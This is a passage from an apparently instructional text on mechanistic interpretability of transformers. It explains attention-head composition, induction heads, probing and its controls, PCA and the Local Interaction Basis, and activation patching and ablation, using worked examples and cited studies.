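When one head uses the output of an earlier one, the heads compose. There are three routes:

- In query composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's query and changes what it looks for.
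- In key composition, the output enters a key and changes which queries that position matches.
- In value composition, the later head moves on what the earlier head wrote.

The first two routes appear in the score table as rows and columns that belong to earlier heads, while value composition appears in $r_{ij}$. Two heads that compose through values act like one extra head whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the pair moves information forward by two positions.

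Elhage and colleagues also measured how well two heads fit together from the weights alone. If $G_1=W_VW_O$ belongs to the earlier head and $\Omega_2$ to the later one, the strength of key composition is

$$\frac{\lVert\Omega_2G_1^{\top}\rVert}{\lVert\Omega_2\rVert\,\lVert G_1\rVert}$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Their first diagram of a two-layer model showed significant composition with only one first-layer head. They later found that a bug in their software had computed a different product. The corrected diagram contained more composition, mainly because two of the second-layer heads also used a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Even a correct score of this kind describes only what two heads could exchange. If the earlier head writes almost nothing on a particular input, a good fit between the weights makes no difference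 there, and only the cache can reveal that.

### An induction head in numbers

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. For example, a two-layer attention-only model (one without MLPs) should continue the input A B C A with B. At every position, a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity, so at B it writes that the previous token was A. At the final A, a second-layer head forms a query from the current token and compares it with the keys. The key at B matches best because it contains the first head's record of A. The second head then copies B to the final position and raises B's logit.

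The table below splits the second head's score for attending from the final A to B, with invented numbers:

| Query side, at the final A | Key side: current token (B) | Key side: previous-token output ("A came before") |
|---|---|---|
| Current token (A) | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| Previous-token output ("C came before") | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The entries add up to a score of 6.4 for B. If the scores for the other three positions are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the softmax gives B a weight of 0.99. Without the entry of 6.0, that weight would be 0.23, close to the 0.25 of an even split across four positions. So the head attends to B almost entirely through key composition.

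As in the Alex Hart example, direct logit attribution would identify only the second head, because the first head writes its useful output at another position. The first head's attention pattern isn't much help either, since attending to the previous token could serve many purposes.

Elhage and colleagues tested their induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token. This is good evidence for what the heads do, but another mechanism could produce the same attention pattern. When position embeddings are part of the stream, a first-layer head at the final A can attend to the earlier A and copy its position, and the second head can then attend to the position after it. This is query composition, and it would put the large entry of the score table in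 the row for the first head's output and the column for the position embedding, so the table distinguishes the two mechanisms.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same decomposition to a far larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rows and columns were features, which are directions in the residual stream found by a separately trained network (a sparse autoencoder). These features often have a recognisable meaning. In one example, the prompt is about happy visits to Aunt Sally and breaks off just after a second "Aunt", and the model continues it with "Sally". One group of heads moved information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally", where it became a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to positions with features for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles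 in particular.

Kamath and colleagues then removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the heads that carried most of the information. These made up between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads, so some heads probably compensate when others stop attending. They can't yet automatically find what kept a head from attending elsewhere, so they still have to look for it by hand.

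### Two heads that find the other name

GPT-2 small uses dozens of heads for the Alice and Bob task in the previous section, which researchers call indirect object identification. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, looked for the smallest model that could learn a symbolic version of the task. The input is a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a second marker. The answer is the name that appeared only once. With six names, there are 60 possible inputs. The models had a residual stream of width 8 and no MLPs or normalisation.

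With one layer and one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 per cent. A simplified head shows why it does no better. Suppose the head copies every name with strength $c$, and gives weight $a$ to each of the first two names and $b$ to the third. It then adds $ac$ to the answer's logit and $(a+b)c$ to the repeated name's. If $c$ is positive, the answer can at best tie with the repeated name. If $c$ is negative, the answer beats the repeated name but falls below the four names that aren't in the input.

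A second head removes the problem, because one head can raise the scores of both names while the other lowers the score of the repeated one. Adhikari's one-layer model with two heads, each of width 4, reached 100 per cent accuracy, though on the same 60 inputs it was trained on. Splitting the final stream into its parts showed that the heads had similar roles to these. The first head's output aligned best with the sum of the two names' vectors, and the second head's with the correct name's vector minus the incorrect one's. Adding the two outputs cancels the incorrect name. The roles overlapped, as the second head also wrote somewhat in the direction of the sum.

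The attention patterns are harder to interpret. On average, the second head gave half its weight to the repeated name and nearly a quarter to each of the first two. Adhikari also averaged separately over inputs that repeat the first name and inputs that repeat the second. In each case, the remaining weight went to whichever of the first two names was the answer. The head seems to identify the answer and attend to it.

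In a one-layer model, the key at each position depends only on the token and position there. For a given pair of names, the ratio between the weights on the first two positions must therefore stay the same whichever name comes third. The averages Adhikari reports must combine name pairs on which the head behaves differently. For instance, the head might attend almost entirely to the latest occurrence of one particular name in each pair. That name would be the repeated one on half the inputs and the answer on the other half, which would give exactly the reported averages. With only 60 inputs, it's easy to check this by looking at each attention pattern separately.

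Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which performed about as well. To see how the heads compose, he subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values. Accuracy fell by about 100 percentage points for queries, 93 for values and 27 for keys. So this model relies mainly on query and value composition, whereas the induction head above relies on key composition. Changing the queries left accuracy near zero, much worse than guessing between the two names, so the change must be causing systematic errors. The size of the fall is therefore a poor measure of how much information the query normally carries.

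### The subspaces that heads use to communicate

Each entry in a score table covers everything one component writes, although a head may respond to only a small part of it. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced ACC++ to isolate that part. The method uses the singular value decomposition of the head's query-key matrix:

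$$\Omega=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^{\top},\qquad x_i\,\Omega\,x_j^{\top}=\sum_k (x_i\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

Each $u_k$ is a query-side direction that the head compares with one key-side direction $v_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the comparison. The number of pairs is at most the head's width. Anything in the residual stream outside these directions doesn't affect where the head attends.

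ACC++ starts with one head that attends strongly from one position to another. On the query side, it pairs every earlier component with every direction $u_k$ and calculates what the component wrote along that direction. Each pair is a candidate signal. The method then estimates how much each candidate raised the attention weight after the softmax, including its effects on competing positions. It does this with integrated gradients, which scales all the scores up from zero to their actual values and adds up each candidate's effect along the way.

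Next, the method removes candidates in order of their estimated effect, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals. On the key side, the method does the same but removes each candidate from every source position at once. The threshold is a constant, between 1.5 and 2.5, divided by the number of available positions. For example, with 15 positions and a constant of 2.5, the threshold is about 0.17.

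Repeating this for the heads that sent the signals builds a circuit for a single prompt from one forward pass. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the average circuit had 85 nodes and 154 connections, compared with 205 and 639 for the earlier version of the method. Most signals used one direction. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B.

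Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small attends from the last position to the answer's name whichever order the names came in, but the signals it receives show that it locates the name differently in each case. When the answer was the second of the two names, four earlier heads had marked it with a signal that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer came first, that signal was unavailable, and the head received more general signals about parallel structure.

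ACC++ selects signals for their effect on an attention weight, so it can select signals that don't affect the answer. Franco and colleagues checked this by removing selected signals from the model, which often changed task performance much more than removing random ones. The circuits ACC++ finds can include a signal that an MLP wrote, but not what caused the MLP to write it.

### Are the heads with the right pattern the ones that matter?

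A common shortcut is to pick heads whose attention patterns fit the task and assume that these heads carry it out. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tests this assumption in the language models Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its MLP weights for each token.

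The models did four tasks:

- indirect object identification
- completing a range of years with a later year
- continuing a series such as the days of the week
- recalling which of two people lives in which city

For each task, Xu chose the heads that attended most strongly to the relevant position, usually the top five. He replaced their outputs with the average over the batch and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, he repeated this with ten random draws of the same number of heads from the same layers. The table gives the change in percentage points, with the average for the random heads in brackets.

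| Task and pattern | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names: attends to the answer | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Names: attends to the repeated name | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |
| Years: attends to the start year | −69 (0.0) | −1 (0.0) | −5 (0.0) |
| Series: attends to the current item | −38 (−21.0) | −81 (−57.5) | −2 (−21.3) |

Heads with the same attention pattern can be important in one model and irrelevant in another. Pythia has the sharpest example of a head that attends to the answer's name, which gets about 20 times as much attention as the repeated name. But removing this head and the next four did no harm. The largest fall in the table, 81 points for OLMo on the series task, is weaker evidence than it looks because all five heads were in the first layer, where removing any five heads does great damage.

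Results varied even more between models for heads chosen, regardless of the task, because they attend to the previous token. Removing them lowered accuracy on the names task by 82 points in Pythia but raised it by 6 points in OLMo and 26 points in OLMoE.

A head can contribute to a task even if removing it does no harm. In Pythia, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name lowered accuracy by 33 points. Removing both these heads and the heads that attend to the answer lowered it by 53 points, and the average logit difference fell from +4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name had the higher logit on average. The heads that attend to the answer probably matter most when the others are missing. Removing heads can also change the logits while barely affecting accuracy. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name left accuracy almost unchanged, but the logit difference fell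 from 3.95 to 0.95.

On the city task, the pattern selected five heads in Pythia that lowered the model's accuracy. They attended to the correct city, but removing all five raised accuracy from 49 to 86 per cent, and removing any one of them also raised it. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt. When Xu excluded heads of that kind and selected again, removing the new group lowered accuracy by 16 points. Excluding such heads failed in OLMo, where 78 per cent of all heads attend mainly to the first token and some of them help with the task. Xu therefore recommends removing the selected heads one at a time to separate those that help from those that interfere.

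Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model have the same main group of heads with a similar effect. This somewhat overstates the differences, because on the city task the previous-token heads were the main group in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them lowered the score by 32 and 38 points. Even so, the table supports the case against choosing heads by pattern alone, since several groups have the expected pattern but little or no effect. It's less clear why the models differ, because Xu examined only one training run of each, and in an earlier experiment with a smaller model, six runs that differed only in their random seed developed different induction heads.

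## Which variable does a cached activation encode?

A researcher finds out what a cached vector stands for by comparing it with variables whose values are known for every input. In a small algorithmic task, most of the work is choosing the variables and checking that the match isn't a coincidence.

### From candidate variables to groups

The candidate variables come from algorithms that could solve the task. For the strings of six brackets, an algorithm that tracks depth could use the number of opening brackets, the final depth and the lowest depth reached. An algorithm that cancels matching pairs could use the number of adjacent pairs. The raw tokens are also candidates, because an activation that seems to encode depth may encode only the last bracket.

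The researcher then caches one activation, at one component and position, for every input. If there are too many inputs to cache them all, a sample should contain similar numbers of inputs for each value of the variable. For example, only 5 of the 64 bracket strings are balanced, so a rule that always answers "unbalanced" is right 92 per cent of the time. Finally, the researcher groups the cached vectors by each candidate variable in turn and measures how much of their variation the grouping explains.

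### Four measures on a parity task

Let $a(x)$ be the cached vector for input $x$, $\mu$ the average over all inputs, and $\mu_v$ the average over the $N_v$ inputs where the variable has value $v$. Researchers mostly use these four measures:

- The difference of class means, for a variable with two values, is the vector $\mu_1-\mu_0$.
- The fraction of variance explained compares the spread between groups with the total spread:

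$$\frac{\sum_v N_v\,\lVert\mu_v-\mu\rVert^2}{\sum_x\lVert a(x)-\mu\rVert^2}$$

- Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores the labels. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The researcher checks which candidates line up with the leading directions.
- A linear probe learns weights $w$ and a constant $c$ so that $w\cdot a(x)+c$ predicts the variable.

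Take an invented model that reads two bits and has to say whether they differ. Let $p$ and $q$ stand for the bits, with −1 for a 0 and +1 for a 1, and suppose that the residual stream contains the vector $(5p, q, 0)$. Two neurons read the stream with a weight of 1/5 on the first coordinate and add their outputs to the third:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-p-q)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so $h$ is 2 when the bits match and 0 when they differ. The table gives each measure before and after the neurons write.

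| Variable | Distance between class means | Variance explained | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 10, then 10 | 96%, then 93% | 100%, then 100% |
| Second bit | 2, then 2 | 4%, then 4% | 100%, then 100% |
| Parity | 0, then 2 | 0%, then 4% | 75%, then 100% |

A large difference of means shows that the average vector changes with the variable, and it gives a direction for later interventions. But the length of the difference vector depends on how strongly the model writes the variable, and it ignores the spread within each class. The information can also be present when the difference is zero. For example, before the neurons write, both parity classes have the same mean, although the four inputs have four different vectors.

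The fraction of variance explained uses a separate mean for each value of the variable, so it also works for a variable with many values whose mean activations don't lie along a line. A high fraction shows that the variable dominates the activation, but a low one doesn't show that the variable is unimportant, since the neurons here rely on the second bit as much as on the first. Chance also inflates the fraction when the variable divides the inputs into many groups. If the labels are random, $G$ groups over $N$ inputs explain $(G-1)/(N-1)$ of the variance on average. For sums modulo 113, that is under 1 per cent with all 12,769 pairs, but about 50 per cent in a sample with two pairs for each sum.

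PCA can reveal a variable that wasn't on the list of candidates. In the example, the first component is the first bit. After the neurons write, the second bit and parity have equal variance, so PCA may return any two perpendicular mixtures of them. PCA also can't find more directions than the activation has dimensions, while models may represent more features than that, which is called superposition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as a key reason PCA has become less popular.

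The probe can rescale each coordinate, so it treats both bits alike. High accuracy shows that a later component could obtain the variable from a weighted sum of the coordinates, but not that any component does so.

Variables in trained networks also account for very unequal shares of the variance in activations. In an experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a small network learned to classify its inputs by two independent features, one linear in the input and the other highly nonlinear. It classified both perfectly on held-out inputs. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the linear feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the nonlinear one only about 5 per cent, though the network read both out in the same way. The leading principal components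 showed clear clusters for the linear feature and almost no trace of the nonlinear one. Training the network on the nonlinear feature first narrowed the gap, so part of the difference in variance reflects the order of learning rather than the feature's role in the answer.

### Why mutual information cannot locate a computation

Mutual information measures how much an activation $A$ reduces the uncertainty about a variable $V$:

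$$I(V;A)=H(V)-H(V\mid A)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, the uncertainty in bits. This measure makes no assumption about how the model encodes the variable, so it can't distinguish a raw input from a finished calculation. In the parity example, the stream determines both bits from the start, so it carries one full bit of information about parity both before and after the neurons compute it.

The same holds for any token with its own embedding vector. The embedding of 57 identifies the number and so determines whether it is odd, divisible by three or prime. Its mutual information with each of these properties is therefore at its maximum before the first layer runs. Later layers can only process what is already in the residual stream, so the mutual information for all positions taken together can fall but never rise. It can rise at a single position when a head brings in information from elsewhere,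 but this doesn't show that the model has calculated anything from that information.

An arbitrarily powerful probe measures mutual information, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, so it has the same defect. Layers differ in how simply a probe can read the variable. The neurons in the example raise the accuracy of the best linear probe from 75 to 100 per cent, which shows where the model computed parity. Linear probes are a natural choice because each neuron, query, key and value starts with a weighted sum of the residual stream.

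A linear probe can still miss the intermediate steps of a calculation, and parity can be computed through more than one set of them. The two neurons above distinguish "both 0" from "both 1" but give the same output for the two mixed cases. Replacing $p+q$ with $p-q$ would produce a pair that distinguishes the mixed cases but gives the same output for the other two. Lampinen and colleagues note that no transformation, linear or not, fully converts one pattern into the other, because each discards different information. Two models can therefore compute the same function while their neurons match different candidates, and a list of candidates with only the inputs and the answer would miss the difference.

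### Controls for probes

A probe can memorise its labels. In an untrained adder of width 128, the embeddings of the 113 numbers are random vectors. There are fewer vectors than dimensions, so a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labelling of the numbers, from "prime" to coin tosses. Testing on held-out pairs doesn't detect this, because the same numbers also appear in the training pairs. The researcher has to hold out some of the numbers themselves. A second check is to shuffle the labels among the numbers and train a new probe. If the new probe does as well as the original, the original's accuracy isn't evidence that the embeddings encode whether a number is prime.

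An untrained model shows how much the architecture and the input provide without any learning. Section 1's example of a random head from which a probe can read the number of opening brackets is typical. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to an experiment in which standard brain-scan analyses found responses to social scenes in a dead fish. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the model and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one:

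$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{copies that score at least as well}\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it comes from the tokens and survives a pass through random layers.

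Another comparison kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers above them. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates. With random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent by the end of the model, while the trained layers did significantly better. Only the difference between the trained and random layers can be credited to the trained layers. A comparison with random guessing would also have credited them with information that was already in the embeddings.

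Finding out which of two correlated variables an activation encodes requires inputs where one varies and the other stays fixed. Every balanced string has three opening brackets, so a probe trained to detect balance may only detect equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. That rule classifies 49 of the 64 strings correctly. A better test uses only the 20 strings with three brackets of each kind, of which 5 are balanced and 15 are not. The number of opening brackets is constant in this group, so a probe that separates balanced from unbalanced strings must use something else, such as the order of the brackets. But a linear probe on 16 numbers can fit almost any labelling of 20 points, so a reliable test needs longer strings.

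Sharkey and colleagues advise treating a probe's result only as a hypothesis about what the model uses, even if the probe passes all these controls.

### Periodic and linear terms in a subtraction model

Probes can find only variables that the researcher has thought of. When a task has two operands, a plot can reveal others. *2 digit subtraction*, a LessWrong post, studies a one-layer transformer that completes $a-b=$ with the sign of the difference and then its size. It plots neuron activations over the whole grid of operands, with $a$ on one axis and $b$ on the other. A linear term appears as a steady slope and a periodic term as repeating stripes.

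Both appeared. The inputs to the neurons, before the ReLU, roughly followed

$$n(a,b)\approx m(a-b)+k+A\cos(2\pi f a+\alpha)+B\cos(2\pi f b+\beta)$$

with different constants for each neuron. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, showed three main frequencies, 0.33, 0.39 and 0.48 cycles per unit, so the patterns repeat about every two to three numbers. The formula describes one order of the operands. For the other order, the model reuses the same calculation with the operands swapped, because one head always attends to the larger number and another to the smaller.

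Grouping activations by the difference $a-b$, the obvious candidate for this task, would have been misleading. Averaging over all pairs with the same difference keeps the linear term but largely cancels the waves in $a$ and $b$. The neuron would then seem to encode the difference, and the researcher would dismiss the rest as noise.

To check the description, the author replaced the inputs of all neurons with the fitted values. Accuracy fell only from 99.94 to 99.92 per cent, and the loss rose from 0.0181 to 0.0222. The fits explained 95 per cent of the variation in the activations after the ReLU. An earlier fit to the two heads' input to the neurons explained about 97 per cent, but using it in the model raised the loss to 0.0341. The two percentages describe different activations, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they show that the share of variation a fit leaves unexplained is a poor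 guide to how much it raises the loss. Leaving out the frequencies next to the main peaks raised the loss more than tenfold.

The account is weaker for what happens after the ReLU. There, the waves in $a$ and $b$ should combine into products, which the model can use to build waves that depend only on the difference between $a$ and $b$. Replacing the activations with a formula based on this idea cut accuracy to 19.79 per cent. Increasing the product term by a constant factor restored accuracy to 98.79 per cent, but the author had no good explanation for why the increase was necessary. The final scores seem to oscillate only with the difference, but the author ran out of time to test how the other waves cancel, and was about 85 per cent confident in the whole algorithm.

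### Weighting directions by their effect

PCA ranks directions by how much the activation varies along them, even if nothing later in the model responds to them. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) introduced a basis of the same name (LIB) that also accounts for how strongly the next layer responds to each direction.

LIB starts with PCA. It drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the others so that each has a variance of 1. Then, working backwards from the end of the model, it calculates the Jacobian $J(x)$ for every input. This is the table of gradients that shows how much each feature of the next layer changes when the activation moves slightly in each direction. A singular value decomposition of all these tables stacked together gives the new directions. They are also the eigenvectors of

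$$M=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x J(x)^{\top}J(x)$$

and each eigenvalue is the average squared response to a small step in that direction. LIB drops directions with eigenvalues near zero and scales the others by the strength of the response.

In the parity example, rescaling turns $(5p,q)$ into $(p,q)$. Suppose the next layer has only the two neurons. Both respond to $p+q$ and neither responds to $p-q$, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 0. LIB keeps a single direction, the sum of the bits, which is what the neurons use. PCA would have ranked the first bit highest because it accounts for 96 per cent of the variance.

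Bushnaq and colleagues tried LIB on five one-layer transformers that add modulo 113, each trained from a different random start. Earlier work identified the Fourier terms these models use. In the middle layer, across the five models, PCA returned about 14 directions that had no apparent effect on the output, while LIB returned 3. In the last layer, PCA returned many such directions and LIB returned none.

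LIB did less well on the other goals. Ideally, each direction would follow a single frequency. The table shows how many of the top ten directions in each of three layers had at least 90 per cent of their variance explained by one frequency.

| Method | Model 0 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 |

The whole advantage comes from one model. LIB is also designed to produce few connections between directions in neighbouring layers. It needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three. So on modular addition, LIB succeeded mainly at discarding what the model doesn't use, and much less at separating what it does use into meaningful variables.

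The result was clearer in a small image classifier, where LIB found one direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread the distinction over several. The correct category explained only 54 per cent of the variance along one such direction, but setting the activation along that direction to its average for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent.

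LIB did not make the activations of the language models GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M easier to interpret. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions followed the position in the text, and PCA found similar directions. Most of the others had no clear meaning. The strongest examples for one direction were mostly the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but texts with intermediate values had nothing to do with hawks or graphics cards, so a label based on the top examples alone would have been wrong. LIB produced sparser connections in some layers, and more consistently in TinyStories-1M, but not enough to separate either model into readable parts.

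Bushnaq and colleagues suspect superposition. LIB can return at most one direction per dimension, so if a model represents more features than it has dimensions, some directions must mix several features. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits their impression that sparse autoencoders, which can return more directions than dimensions, find features that are easier to interpret.

### After the Local Interaction Basis

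Some later methods also weight by effect but don't use the full procedure. *IMPACT* (2025) multiplies each entry of the activations' covariance matrix by the importance of its two coordinates, calculated from gradients. This is simpler than LIB but can't always identify a combination of coordinates. In the parity example, it would weight the two bits equally and wouldn't show that only their sum matters. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses the matrix $M$ for a physics model, with gradients of the final output instead of the next layer. It keeps a direction only if it also appears in a separate set of data, which is a useful control for any method that finds directions without labels.

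Bushnaq and Braun, two of LIB's developers, have since moved from splitting activations to splitting weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced this approach on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

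$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which removes the limit that may have made LIB fail. VPD trains the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. The output should stay nearly the same when the unneeded pieces are partly or wholly removed, even if an adversary chooses the most damaging combination of removals.

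The developers report that most pieces have a recognisable role, and that they used some of these pieces to edit the model's weights and change its predictions about emotions. This is much better than LIB's result on language models, though it comes from the developers' own evaluation of one small model. Pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. If that is common, the cached output of a single head may contain only part of a variable, and a researcher who tests heads one at a time could find a weak match in each and miss the strong match in the sum of their outputs.

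## Does the model use what the activation contains?

Activation patching, which changed the predicted surname in the Alex Hart example, can test whether a model uses a variable that a probe has found.

### Two caches and a third run

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, explains patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The procedure has three steps:

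1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, which calls for "Paris", and cache the activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, which calls for "Rome", and cache those activations too. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one activation with its clean value, for example the output of one MLP at the end of the landmark's name. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

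If the answer moves towards "Paris", the activation carries information about the landmark, and later components respond to it. With $L$ for the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", the recovery score is

$$R=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}}-L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The score is then 6/8, or 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the difference, and a score of 1 means it restored the clean result. Scores can also be negative or above 1. If the model barely distinguishes the two inputs, the denominator is close to zero and the score means little.

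The researcher repeats the third step for every layer and position of interest, usually starting with the residual stream and then moving on to single heads and MLPs. In large models, gradients can approximate the results with much less compute.

### Which inputs to pair

Patching finds only components that handle the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how the choice of inputs changes which components it finds. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation finds components that process the language. A component that detects that the answer must be a place does the same thing for both landmarks, so patching with the first pair can't find it.

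For the bracket task, a useful pair is `(()())` and `())(()`. The second string swaps the second and fifth brackets of the first, so it is unbalanced but has three of each kind. A head that only counts brackets would produce nearly the same output for both, so patching it would change little.

The choice makes a large difference. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tried to rediscover the heads that GPT-2 small uses for the Alice and Bob task. Patching detected one of the three heads that copy the answer to the end when they changed the repeated name, but almost every version of the method detected all three when they changed the first two names instead.

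Researchers have also made corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens. This saves them from writing a second prompt, but it can disturb the mechanism they want to study. In clean runs, the three copying heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, they gave the two names almost equal attention, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that control where the copying heads attend recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 when the corrupted prompt used real names.

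Adding noise to an activation also removes more information than replacing it with one from a well-chosen second prompt. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) reports a test on GPT-2 with short prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model continues with a number 88.1 per cent of the time. Adding noise to the input of one head in layer 5 lowered this to 82.5 per cent, while giving the head a different number left it at 88.0 per cent. The head probably helps the model recognise that there is a number before the hyphen, whatever that number is.

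### Logit difference, probability and accuracy

The three common measures can rank the same components differently. Take two input pairs on which the model chooses between two answers. In the corrupted runs, the logit differences are −6 and −1. Restoring component X helps only on the first pair, and restoring component Y helps only on the second:

| Restored component | First pair | Second pair | Average rise in logit difference | Average rise in probability | Rise in accuracy |
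|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −6 to −2 | stays at −1 | 2 | 6 points | 0 points |
| Y | stays at −6 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 23 points | 50 points |

X has twice as large an effect as Y when measured by logit difference. Y ranks higher on both probability and accuracy because it acts where the two answers have nearly equal logits. X has no effect on accuracy because it doesn't change which answer the model prefers.

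Zhang and Nanda found a similar disagreement in GPT-2 XL when they restored MLP outputs on factual prompts. The effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. A researcher using probability would therefore see a much larger gap between the last token and the middle ones.

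Probability can also hide components that work against the answer. In the corrupted runs on the names task, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03. One head known to work against the answer lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads. The logit difference has no such floor, and the head stood out on that metric.

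The logit difference can mislead in another way. If it is −4 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean run, a patch that breaks the model and makes the two answers' logits equal gets a recovery score of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the individual logits too, although when measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

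Patching replaces one answer's information with another's, while ablation is meant to remove information. Ablation still requires a replacement for the component's output $a(x)$, and the choice of replacement affects the result. In the table, $\mu$ is the average output over a reference set of inputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance from $\mu$.

| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | Average squared change in the output |
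|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | the whole output, including its constant part | $\sigma^2+\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ |
| Mean | $\mu$ | whatever varies across the reference inputs | $\sigma^2$ |
| Resample | the output for a random other input | the link to the current input | $2\sigma^2$ |
| Optimal | the constant $a^*$ that does least damage | whatever varies across the inputs | $\sigma^2+\lVert a^*-\mu\rVert^2$ |

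If a head writes 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the other half, the average squared change is 26 for zero ablation, 1 for mean ablation and 2 for resampling. Mean ablation makes the smallest change, but it inserts a 5, which the head never writes in an ordinary run. Resampling inserts a value that the head does write, but this value may conflict with what the other components have written about the input.

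*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which found the circuit for the names task, used mean ablation because later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. The average was taken over sentences with three different names. Ordinary task sentences always repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name was repeated.

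Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two causes of the damage. Deletion removes information that the model needs, and spoofing inserts information that misleads it. Their optimal ablation uses the constant

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{loss}\big(M_a(x),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction and $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$. They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage to spoofing.

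For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small on the names task, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by the older methods was therefore caused by the inserted value. However, $a^*$ only has to keep the loss low, so it may be unlike any normal output. If most of the bracket strings are unbalanced, it could push every answer towards "unbalanced", so, as with probes, the set should contain equal numbers of balanced and unbalanced strings.

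### Corrupting and restoring give different results

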